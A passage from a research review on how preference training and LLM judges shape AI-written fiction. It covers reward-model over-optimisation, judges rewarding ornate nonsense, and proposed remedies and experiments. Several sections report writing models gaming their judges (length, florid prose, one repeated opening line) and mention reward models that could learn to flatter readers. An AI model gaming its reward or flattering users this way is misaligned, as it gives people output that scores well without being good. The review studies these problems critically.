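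Quality also rises and then falls under DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted those verdicts well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

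### Training a model on a judge's taste in stories

Raychev and colleagues ran a similar experiment on fiction. Their gold standard was the 32-billion-parameter judge that matches Reddit's votes 79% of the time. They trained smaller judges on its labels, some to give a verdict directly and others to reason first. They then used each small judge to train a Qwen3 writing model by online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new stories during training. At each step, the model wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The small judge compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs on which its two verdicts cancelled out.

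Every ten steps, the researchers saved a sample of the model's stories. The gold judge compared samples from different stages and models, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means winning about 91%.

Although the reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of human stories, the direct judges trained the writing model with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings:

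| Writing model | Judge | Lead of the directly judged model (95% interval) | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

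Three of the intervals include zero. The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs, which could matter because each rating comes from a single run.

The clearest case of over-optimisation comes from a separate set of ratings for 4-billion-parameter models. When the reasoning judge trained the writing model, the gold judge's rating of it peaked at 803 after 320 steps and fell to 501 by step 460. Between those steps, the reasoning judge's own rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972. These ratings imply that the gold judge would prefer the earlier stories about 85% of the time, while the reasoning judge would prefer the later ones about 72% of the time. The model trained by the direct judge peaked at 961.

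The size of that fall is uncertain because the ratings are noisy. The same model was rated 577 only ten steps before the end, and choosing the highest of about 47 ratings as the peak makes any later decline look larger. When Raychev and colleagues rated all eight settings together, the average fall from peak to finish was 130 points under reasoning judges and 60 under direct ones.

Accuracy poorly predicted how good the resulting writing model would be, even among versions of the same judge. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold labels on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better-rated writing model. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, while a writing model in training can trigger the same mistake thousands of times. A judge that errs at random on one pair in five may be safer to train against than one that errs on one pair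 in ten but always in favour of florid prose.

Larger judges generally helped. A 4-billion-parameter writing model peaked at 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter direct judge and at 1,488 with one its own size. Under a reasoning judge, larger writing models peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter model peaked at about step 130, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. Raychev and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may find the judge's weaknesses faster. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect, as the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for two sizes of language model.

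Moving further from the starting point didn't always hurt. In another set of runs with a direct judge, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from under 400 to 1,122. Those runs lasted only 260 steps, so the rating might have declined with longer training.

No person read the stories in any of these comparisons, so nobody has confirmed either the gains or the decline. The gold judge and the small judges that came out ahead are all Qwen3 models that give direct verdicts. If the gold judge overrates some writing habit, the small judges may have learned to overrate it too, and the rising ratings could be over-optimisation that the gold judge can't detect. The fall under the reasoning judge could also be an error in the gold judge's ratings.

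Raychev and colleagues used a much larger Qwen3 model to compare the peak stories from two of the settings. It chose the directly judged model's stories in 42 of 80 pairs, which is inconclusive about which kind of judge trains better writing. The result is more informative about the gold judge, which belongs to the same model family. The gold judge's ratings imply about 60 wins in those 80 pairs, a far bigger difference than the larger model found.

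Neither judge's verdicts reflect how similar the stories had become. When the writing model and the judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the directly judged model's peak stories began with the same line. This model came close to the made-up example of one that opened every story with a lighthouse lamp, and training rewarded it for doing so.

### Length, ornament and nonsense

A writing model can most easily exploit length, which the reward model trained on unfiltered Reddit pairs strongly favoured. Tone and layout can matter as much. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked LLM judges to score chatbot answers overall and on five criteria. Across the models they tested, the style score correlated with the overall score at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. The correlation for style is so close to 1 that the judges may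 only have repeated their overall score as the style score.

Their rewriting experiment is better evidence. They changed a strong model's answers in one way at a time and measured how much of its score it lost:

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, with unusual words removed | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
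| Rewritten in an irritating, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The changes differ in size, since one wrong fact leaves most of an answer intact while sarcasm alters every sentence. The judge was also a small model from 2024, and the answers weren't fiction. Still, training a writing model against such a judge would do little to discourage repetition and would discourage brevity and sarcasm, which are essential to many comic stories.

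Newer judges also have preferences that experts don't share. In *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, judges based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 all favoured document analyses produced with a set of structured prompts over simpler ones. Four experts were split when they judged the analyses without knowing which was which.

Ornate language can mislead a judge even when the sentences mean almost nothing. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes experiments by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He produced increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He then asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate their literary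 quality out of ten, and repeated the tests many times.

The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. One highly rated version included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them, though any such change didn't cover the new phrases.

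Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge who wasn't involved in Heilig's work, doubts that people are so different from the models. Readers have admired obscure prose before, and having people rate the same sentences would show how far the models' ratings differ from people's. Heilig's method may also exaggerate the problem for training, because LLMs tend to make more errors when they mark texts one at a time than when they compare two.

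In a study by Moëll, a DeepSeek reasoning model sorted 30 real texts into six levels of quality, from canonical literature to anonymous forum posts, with 79% accuracy, though it may have recognised some of the famous ones. This is compatible with Heilig's apparently contrary result because nobody wrote those texts to score well with a language model, whereas Heilig's sentences combine the surface signs of literature without the meaning that normally comes with them. Training a writing model against a judge moves its output from the first kind of text towards the second.

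GPT-5's fiction gives some reason to suspect that this has happened. It wrote the line about the whisper that embarrassed the chairs, and Heilig warns that such tastes can pass from one model to the next when companies use models to judge each other's work. New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) describes a similar style in the stories ChatGPT writes when asked for something "literary", where everything hums or sits hushed and strings of negations lead up to florid metaphors that don't quite make sense.

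This could have another cause. In the forum post *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, a user blames the "light nonsense" in GPT-5's stories on a high sampling temperature. Setting the temperature to zero fixed most of the problem, but only in a different version, GPT-5-chat, so the change of model may explain the improvement. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which rewards shaped GPT-5's fiction, so Heilig's results show that GPT-5 rates such prose highly, but not that it learned to write that way from a judge.

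Models that judge their own drafts, as DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's do, also risk reinforcing their existing style if they reward text for resembling their own. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, researchers retested 50 published habits of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the habits had mostly disappeared, but the models' preference for their own texts over those of people and other models had grown stronger.

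### Do newer models write worse?

In autumn 2026 the start-up investor Y Combinator invited founders to build language models that write better. Jared Friedman, a partner at the firm, claimed that models had "actually gotten worse at writing" as they improved at code and mathematics, and that the rewards that make them good at code also flatten their style. The notice, quoted in full in *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026), contains no data, and Y Combinator stands to profit if founders and customers believe it.

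Sam Altman's admission about GPT-5.2's writing supports Friedman's point about priorities, but it concerns only one model. It also suggests a lack of attention to writing, which is a different problem from training too hard on a bad measure of it.

Thomas Hikaru Clark, Matias Martin and Kyle Mahowald found that model prose has become denser and relies more than human prose does on grammatical constructions known to slow readers down (reported in Physics arXiv Blog, 2026, *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*). They attribute this to training for mathematics, code and reasoning, which rewards packing in information more than being understood. Fogarty also reports that the company Parse sent the same 1,500 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT and found that "I'd" had become much more common in the answers.

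Dense prose can be excellent, and a narrator may say "I'd" as often as the story requires, so neither change by itself makes the fiction worse. Density could still matter to general readers, who liked the 2024 models' excerpts partly because they were easy to read. If newer models' prose is harder to follow, their advantage with those readers may have shrunk.

Users' impressions that a model has got worse are unreliable because their standards rise. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* describes an analysis by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of more than 1.2 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Arena, where visitors can vote that both answers are bad. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of such votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. First-time voters were 11.6 points harsher than first-time voters a year earlier, so tiredness with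 the site can't be the whole explanation. Across all models, the share rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%, because better models kept being released.

Those votes cover chat in general, but readers of fiction have an extra reason to grow harsher. Someone who has read twenty stories about Elias and his lighthouse will enjoy the next one less, even if the model hasn't changed. To separate a real decline from this effect, researchers would need blind comparisons of stories by old and new models, with some readers who have seen little machine-written fiction. None of these measurements meets those conditions, so Friedman's claim remains unproven for stories.

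## Can different data or different rewards do better?

Different training data and rewards have made machine-written stories more varied and have produced paragraphs that professional writers prefer. But nearly all the tests used short texts, and each method addresses only one or two of the causes of weak or repetitive writing.

### Learning from editors' corrections

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on corrections, which, unlike ordinary preference labels, show what was wrong with a text. Expert writers had edited 1,282 machine-written paragraphs of 150 to 400 words to remove clichés, needless explanation and other weak phrasing. Each paragraph also had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

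Every correction supplies two kinds of training example. One trains the model to pick the edited version over the original, and the other trains it to predict the score of a single version. Both versions usually describe the same events, so the model learns about phrasing but very little about plot.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also assembled a benchmark of 4,729 judgements from five datasets. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each system matched the label:

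| Type of pair | Pairs | Edit-trained model | o3 | GPT-4o | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human against machine | 1,120 | 99.8 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Stories from *Art or Artifice?* | 144 | 80.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| Unseen drafts and edits | 1,206 | 72.6 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 56.5 |
| Human against human | 300 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Public votes on Arena | 1,959 | 51.0 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
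| Average of the five | | 74.3 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 65.0 |

GPT-4o preferred the machine's text in more than 90% of the pairs that compared human and machine writing. In one example from the paper, an LLM judge chose its own version of a restaurant scene over the original by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. The narrator in the LLM's version says that this was the moment when social class became visible, and the judge praised the passage for its emotional depth.

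The edit-trained model's lead comes from two rows of the table. One is human-against-machine pairs, where a commercial AI detector does as well without measuring quality, so the reward model may simply be detecting machine prose. The other is unseen edits, which come from the same collection as the model's training data. On the remaining three datasets, o3 does as well or better.

A test with new text gives stronger evidence. Nine professional writers ranked three versions of 100 short pieces of fiction, non-fiction and marketing: an LLM's draft, a random edit by a fine-tuned model, and the edit that the reward model scored highest out of 20. The average ranks, with 1 as the best, were 2.26 for drafts, 2.09 for random edits and 1.58 for the selected edits, so most of the improvement came from the reward model's selection. The writers agreed with its ranking on 66% of pairs overall. An individual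 writer agreed 55% of the time when the model's scores for a pair were within half a point, and 80% when they were more than three points apart.

Reinforcement learning puts far more pressure on a reward model than selecting from 20 edits does, so it could still lead to over-optimisation. Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained a later version on paragraphs by prize-winning authors, all scored 10, and published work by creative writing students, all scored 7.5. It rated prize-winning authors at a median of 8.9 and LLMs working from short prompts at 4.8 to 6.6. The gap is weak evidence about quality because the training scores reflected the writers' standing rather than a reading of the paragraphs.

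Expert edits are also scarce. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) introduces a much larger dataset of 317 million judgements across seven creative domains, including writing and humour. The judgements come from the people who decide what succeeds in each field, such as editors, juries and voters. Their decisions can depend on reputation and timing as well as the work, as Reddit's votes do.

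### Giving unusual stories more weight

A reward model trained on edits still scores one text at a time, so it can't penalise a story for resembling the last one. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed DPO to favour unusual stories. They multiply the loss for each pair by a weight, δ_c, which is larger the more the chosen story differs from others written for the same prompt:

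−δ_c · log σ( β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

They measure the differences with embeddings of meaning and style. They then rescale the weights so that the most typical story gets zero and the weights add up to the number of stories. Suppose four stories have average distances of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7 from the others. Subtracting 0.3 and scaling up gives weights of 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 2.67. A pair won by the most unusual story then counts four times as much as one won by either middle story, and a pair won by the most typical story doesn't count.

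The weights also change the best model under DPO. If a share p of readers prefers A to B, the weighted loss is lowest when

final odds = starting odds × ( p · δ_A / [(1 − p) · δ_B] )^(1/β)

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to write a usual and an unusual opening, and 60% of readers prefer the usual one. If the unusual opening has 1.5 times the weight, the two effects cancel and the model writes each half the time. If it has twice the weight and β is 0.1, the value Chung and colleagues used, the model writes the unusual opening 95% of the time. The weights can change which opening dominates, but a low β still magnifies small differences.

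Chung and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on Reddit stories, using upvotes to measure quality. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, diversity rose by 23% while the score from a reward model trained on the upvotes fell by 5%. The best model's stories varied in meaning almost as much as people's did.

Five of the paper's authors also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They found the new model's set more varied than GPT-4o's in every comparison, and said it had the best story in 68% of them, against 24% for GPT-4o. They also chose the new model's set as more varied than ordinary DPO's by 62% to 26%, but the difference in quality wasn't significant. They read only summaries of the stories, so they couldn't judge the prose.

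Some of the added variety may come from the new model ignoring the prompt. One prompt was a line of dialogue telling a frightened lover that he is now king. GPT-4o wrote about nervous new rulers. The new model's stories included one about a bear prince facing an arranged marriage and another, with no king in its summary, about a child who meets spirits while diving.

Quality fell much further in a later test. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained a model with the same method on their own data. Human raters gave its stories 1.8 out of 5 for quality and 2.95 for variety, and under 2% of the stories were complete according to an automatic check. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos were comparing this method with their own, and such a low figure could reflect their set-up as well as a flaw in the loss function.

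### Choosing different pairs

Lanchantin and colleagues keep DPO's loss and change which stories go into each pair. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. A threshold, ρ, determines which answers count as good and which as poor. If the scores range from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, answers above 7 are good and those below 3 are poor. The method pairs the rarest good answer with the most common poor one. A beekeeper story that scores 7.5 can therefore be the chosen answer even if a more common lighthouse story scores 9.5.

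If the model keeps writing new answers during training, a story stops being chosen once it becomes common. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this by asking Llama 3.1 8B to invent people with a first name, a city of birth and a job. On average, 24% of these details were distinct before training, compared with 9% after ordinary online DPO and 54% after training with the new pairs.

Their main result for stories comes from a model that wrote lists of five keywords for a story title. Its lists were 74.6% more diverse than those from DPO, with a 6.4% lower reward. When an unmodified Llama model turned the keywords into one-paragraph stories, the stories had 15% more distinct words than DPO's and a 2% lower reward. The only measure of quality was a reward model, and because only differences between rewards matter, the percentage drops in reward don't show how much worse the writing was.

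Counting distinct words can also miss deeper similarities between stories. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that even after training designed to preserve diversity, stories still converged on similar emotional arcs and types of opening.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos address repetition more directly by scoring ten stories for the same prompt together. A story can earn a reward for variety only if it passes at least two of three checks: following the prompt, reaching an ending and containing no commentary by the model. The group scores higher when its genres, tones and styles are evenly spread and its names don't recur. A story whose only name is Elias earns 0.55 out of 1 for its names if one of the other nine stories also uses Elias, and 0.02 if five do.

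Human raters gave this method 4.02 out of 5 for quality and 3.87 for variety. An alternative from *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, which rewards a group of answers for being far apart in meaning, scored 4.01 for quality and 2.82 for variety. The basic checks don't test whether the prose is good, so a model could vary its genres and names while overusing the same kinds of metaphor.

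### Judges that give reasons

A more accurate reward model might improve stories without any change to the objective. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trained one to analyse two continuations of a story before choosing between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the example analyses. Li and colleagues kept an analysis only if Gemini chose the same continuation regardless of which came first and its choice matched the human label, which left about 1,400 of more than 4,000 pairs. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the reward model for correct verdicts.

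Li and colleagues' best model agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 54.1% for a scoring model of the same size and 62% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Before reinforcement learning it had reached 63.1%, so rewarding correct verdicts helped here as it did on Reddit stories. The source of the training labels is unclear, because Li and colleagues credit the screenwriters in the main text but LLMs in the appendix.

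The researchers used this judge to train a 72-billion-parameter model, and people compared its stories with others for 300 prompts. They preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons, preferred Gemini's in 25.4%, and rated the rest as ties. Some of this advantage probably came from earlier training on a large collection of stories and on excerpts from published novels. In a fairer comparison, where only the reward model differed, the version trained with the reasoning judge still won 62.7% of the time.

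Li and colleagues credit the judge's detailed feedback for this gain, but the writing model received only a score of +1 if the judge preferred its story to another and −1 otherwise. The feedback can only have helped by making the judge's verdicts more accurate.

### Rubrics that change

Rubric rewards are usually a weighted sum of the scores for each criterion (*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2026). *RLMR* (2025) scores measurable constraints with a checker and quality with a reward model, and adjusts the weights of the two scores during training.

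*Writer-R1* builds a new rubric for each request. A language model proposes 15 to 20 requirements, merges them into five to eight, and describes what would earn each score. The writing model receives the rubric before it starts. Four experts scored anonymised texts, giving the original 8-billion-parameter model an average of 0.592 out of 1 and the trained version 0.741. They used the same criteria as the LLM judges, and the requests ranged from literature to law and finance. The gain therefore mainly shows that the model got better at meeting stated requirements.

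DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and NVIDIA all use rubrics in training, so it matters whether a model can exploit them. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on fiction with a fixed rubric. The model's reward kept rising, but its stories didn't consistently improve when compared with the starting model's.

Their solution adds a new criterion every 100 steps. A frozen copy of the starting model compares the stories on each criterion, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones split the rest equally, so with five criteria, each of the earlier four counts for an eighth.

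People preferred the resulting model to the starting one 70.5% of the time. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it won 73.9% of comparisons, while the model trained on a fixed rubric won 57.5%. On another writing benchmark, the two trained models scored almost the same, 80.9 and 80.3. The starting model has only 4 billion parameters, so beating it is a weak test. The judge used in training is a frozen copy of that starting model, so training can't correct faults that the copy doesn't detect.

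### Writing for a particular reader

A reward model could also learn a separate ranking for each reader or group. The models that Marco and colleagues fitted to individual readers were a small-scale version of this, although many of those readers had rated only a few texts. If a reader prefers quiet endings 65% of the time, it would take about 45 comparisons to distinguish this from no preference with reasonable confidence. With two 550-word stories per comparison, learning that one preference would take more than three hours of reading.

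Some researchers avoid this cost by simulating the reader. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a language model chooses which of two stories to publish while playing a literary editor who values restraint and marks down clichés. *PREFINE* (2025) uses simulated critics and a rubric for each user. *StoryLens* (2026) trains a reward model to guide the rewriting of stories for particular readers, then estimates each reader's satisfaction from a profile. A simulated reader can show whether a model follows a description of someone's taste, but not whether that person would enjoy the story. One dataset for testing this is LiteraryTaste, a 2025 collection of preferences for personalising creative writing, cited in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026).

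Even with real readers, a personal reward could teach a model to flatter them. *PREFINE* cites an experiment in which giving the model details such as the reader's name and age made its stories more engaging. A reward model could learn to favour stories that resemble the reader's life over better-written ones, as with the stories ChatGPT wrote in response to readers' own lives. It could also favour stories that confirm the reader's opinions, and a model trained on it would get little reward for offering a difficult book that the reader might come to love.

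Researchers could test whether readers prefer a story because it includes details from their own lives. They could write two stories for each reader, both suited to the reader's taste in style and subject, and include such details in only one. If readers preferred that story but strangers with similar taste didn't, the details would explain the preference.

Fitting rewards to genres needs less information about individuals. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that models write more predictably than professionals, and that the gap is wider in creative writing than in news or essays. It therefore recommends reward models that take the type of writing into account. Such a model could reward predictable wording in a manual, where it is useful, without favouring it in a short story.

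### Which causes the remedies address

| Remedy | Main cause addressed | Who judged the writing | What they read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from expert edits | Raters' liking for familiar phrasing | Nine professional writers | Short pieces |
| Extra weight for unusual stories | Rare stories staying rare | Five of the authors, later other raters | Summaries, then short stories |
| Rare good answers against common poor ones | Rare stories staying rare | A reward model | Keywords and one-paragraph stories |
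| Scoring ten stories together | Repetition across stories | Three people per set | Short stories |
| Judge that reasons first | Inaccurate verdicts | Human annotators | Story continuations |
| Rubric written for each request | Vague criteria | Four experts and several LLMs | Mixed writing |
| Rubric with new criteria added | Over-optimisation | People and GPT-5.2 | Short fiction |
| Reward for one reader | Differences in taste | Often a simulated reader | Stories |

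Of these remedies, only the edit-trained reward model and *Writer-R1* were evaluated by people described as expert writers or assessors, and neither test was limited to fiction. None of the human tests used a whole novel. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on authors' books, without any preference data, produced writing that both experts and general readers preferred, but that test also used short texts, of at most 450 words.

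Developers could combine several of these methods, for example by using an edit-trained reward for phrasing and a group reward for repetition. To test the result, they would need to give each reader many complete stories by the same model.

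## Does preference training remove weaknesses in the writing or hide them?

Post-training removes most of a base model's incoherence, at least from stories of a few thousand words. It also makes stories more alike, although a trained model can still write many of the stories it no longer produces by default. Raters can easily miss other weaknesses, such as narrators who explain what a story means, in the short texts they compare. Researchers have not yet traced these weaknesses to a stage of training.

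A single passage can't show whether training removed a weakness or only hid it, because the passage looks equally good either way. Researchers can look for a hidden weakness by using unfamiliar prompts, longer pieces or expert readers. They can also check whether an ability that seems lost is still there by changing the kind of request or training the model a little more.

| Outcome | Base model | Trained model, ordinary request | Trained model, harder test |
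|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness removed | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Weakness hidden | Present | Absent | Present |
| Weakness created | Absent | Present | Usually present |
| Ability suppressed | Present | Absent | Present |
| Ability lost | Present | Absent | Absent |

A weakness can also persist unchanged through training. Studies that test only finished models can't show whether training created a weakness or the base model already had it.

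### Asking for several stories at once

Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, a prompting method that tests whether a model can still produce the variety that preference training suppressed. It requires no retraining. The user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. Someone who wants stranger stories can ask only for answers with a probability below 0.10.

The method assumes that a narrowed model gives the most probable reply to any request. If asked for one joke about coffee, it gives the most typical one. If asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it writes different ones, because five copies of one joke would be an improbable reply. Zhang and colleagues argue that the resulting spread approximates the range the model learned in pretraining.

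The tests of verbalized sampling covered ten models, with 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and 30 answers per prompt. The method made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as asking for one answer at a time, and the larger models gained the most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only judge of quality, scored the more varied poems about as highly as the others.

The most useful result comes from Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B, because its developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. The base model's poems scored 45.4% for diversity. When the researchers asked for one poem at a time, the score was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it was about 30% after both stages. DPO therefore roughly halved the variety of single answers but hardly affected the variety available through verbalized sampling, which is consistent with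 suppression rather than removal. The remaining gap below the base model could be a real loss, or it could be nonsense not worth recovering.

People noticed the difference too. Thirty annotators per task rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | Several in a list | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
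| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list did almost as well as asking for a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When the prompt asked for every answer, adding a request for probabilities raised the share of correct answers in the first 100 from 92.4% to 93.8% for a small Llama model, but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o.

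The variety in a list of stories may come from a habit of avoiding repetition rather than from recovering the range the model had after pretraining. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 base models and their post-trained versions for random whole numbers from 0 to 10. When the post-trained models gave one number at a time, they strongly favoured 7. When they gave ten in a row, they spread their choices much more evenly, but most often without a single repeat, which would happen only about once in 650 tries if the numbers were truly random. Whichever explanation is right for the stories, the model must be able to write the other ones in the list.

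The new stories don't necessarily have better prose. For the opening "Without a goodbye", ordinary requests produced three versions in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced a friend's email about moving to Patagonia, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses behind his turntables. These premises have little in common, but the DJ's music ends with "Not a fade-out, not a final crashing cymbal, but an abrupt, jarring silence", the same string of negations that critics have noticed in ChatGPT's literary style.

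Changing a model's weights directly can also recover some variety. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested models on divergent thinking and found that a model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of its output on average. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common words in all three model families tested. Adjusting the weights cut the top ten words' share by 10.2 percentage points. The output was single words, so the result is only weak evidence about plots or voices.

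### Original poems and pleasant ones

West and Potts also held a small poetry contest between a base model, Llama 3.1 70B, and two post-trained versions of it, Meta's own and Tulu 3. Each model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, crowd workers compared pairs drawn from 15 poems, five from each model, and chose the more original poem, the more pleasant one, or the one they preferred. Choices from different workers determined the winner for each topic and question.

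| Contests won, out of four | Base | Meta's version | Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most original | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Most pleasant | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preferred | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34 on average) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Training on such preferences would therefore reward poems for being pleasant but not for being original. Tulu's best coffee poem calls coffee "a soothing friend", while the base model's best has two lines about adenosine and receptors and ends by telling the brain to wake up.

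Four topics is a very small sample, and each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons per contest. If the three models were equally original, one particular model would win all four contests by chance about once in 81 tries. A contest also favors a model whose poems vary widely in quality, because only the best poem counts. The base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference, at 10.5 out of 15, so a typical one was not much liked.

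West and Potts didn't ask the trained models for an original poem, and Zhang and colleagues didn't have people judge originality. Both papers used the same base model and Tulu family, so a simple experiment would fill the gap by adding poems that Tulu writes with verbalized sampling to West and Potts's comparison. If people judged them more original than the base model's, then training suppressed that ability but didn't destroy it.

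Recovering variety is not always worthwhile. Skobelev and colleagues, whose survey experiments showed that fine-tuning can bring models' variety close to people's, also tested four small instruction-tuned models on programming problems. They compared the structure of the models' programs with that of accepted human solutions. Programs from two Gemma models were less varied than people's, while those from two Qwen models were more varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level, increasing variety in the Gemma models and reducing it in the Qwen models.

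This makes human-level diversity a better target than maximum diversity. It also shows that a post-trained model isn't necessarily too uniform at every task. In fiction, too much diversity in the base model is probably the more common problem, since Olmo's base version varied far more in style than the human authors did.

### When instructions and examples stop working

A suppressed ability should return when a user asks for it clearly. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this with questions about everyday decisions on which cultures differ, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of such disagreements, then instructed them to answer from the other.

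The models' ordinary answers mostly took the trained side after a small part of the first pass through the data. Their ability to follow instructions to take the opposite side declined more slowly, but it also fell with longer training or a weaker KL penalty. This happened with SFT, DPO and RLHF. By the end of SFT, Llama almost always gave the trained answer, whichever view the instruction described.

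Refusal explained only a small part of this. In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. Dierking and colleagues then trained the Llama models only to match answers with views. After a few updates, recognition and instruction-following both rose from near zero to more than 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained defaults. The ability was therefore easy to recover, even though no ordinary instruction could elicit it.

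The multiple-choice test may exaggerate the loss. The researchers trained Llama on whole sentences but tested it by comparing the probabilities of the letters A and B, and in three of the twelve SFT runs those letters had almost no probability. Some models that no longer chose the requested answer could still write an argument for it, although this ability also declined later. The training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial models are trained with a mixture of aims.

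Nobody has run this experiment on fiction, but a model that learned to prefer tidy endings might write one even when asked for an ambiguous ending, because it could no longer tell the two apart. GPT-5's reading of Keith Holyoak's poem is a hopeful sign, since the model could explain a kind of writing it had not produced.

Examples are another way to guide a model. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between using examples to elicit something the model already knows how to do, such as translation, and using them to steer it towards something it must learn from the prompt, such as the style of one person's emails. A novelist who pastes in twenty pages and asks for more in the same voice needs the second kind.

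The researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen on more than 90 tasks in which examples must steer the model, including predicting one person's survey answers. The instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. On ordinary tests of ability, it was more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2. After post-training, the models could still use examples to draw on skills they already had, but examples were often less effective at steering them.

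On free-text tasks, the instruction-tuned models assigned less probability to what people had written in 117 of 144 comparisons. This may be partly because they concentrate probability on one phrasing, which leaves little for any other, including those they could write if asked.

A different kind of post-training can avoid this weakness. Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned base models on many examples drawn from the same person or source, and the resulting models usually matched the base models at steering and sometimes beat them. Because they started from base models, the results don't show that a finished chatbot can regain the ability.

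The experiment with the 50 authors fits this pattern, since experts liked GPT-4o's imitations far better when it was fine-tuned on an author's books than when it only had samples in its prompt. Without tests of GPT-4o's base model, nobody can say how much of the prompted model's failure came from post-training.

### Weaknesses in plot and theme

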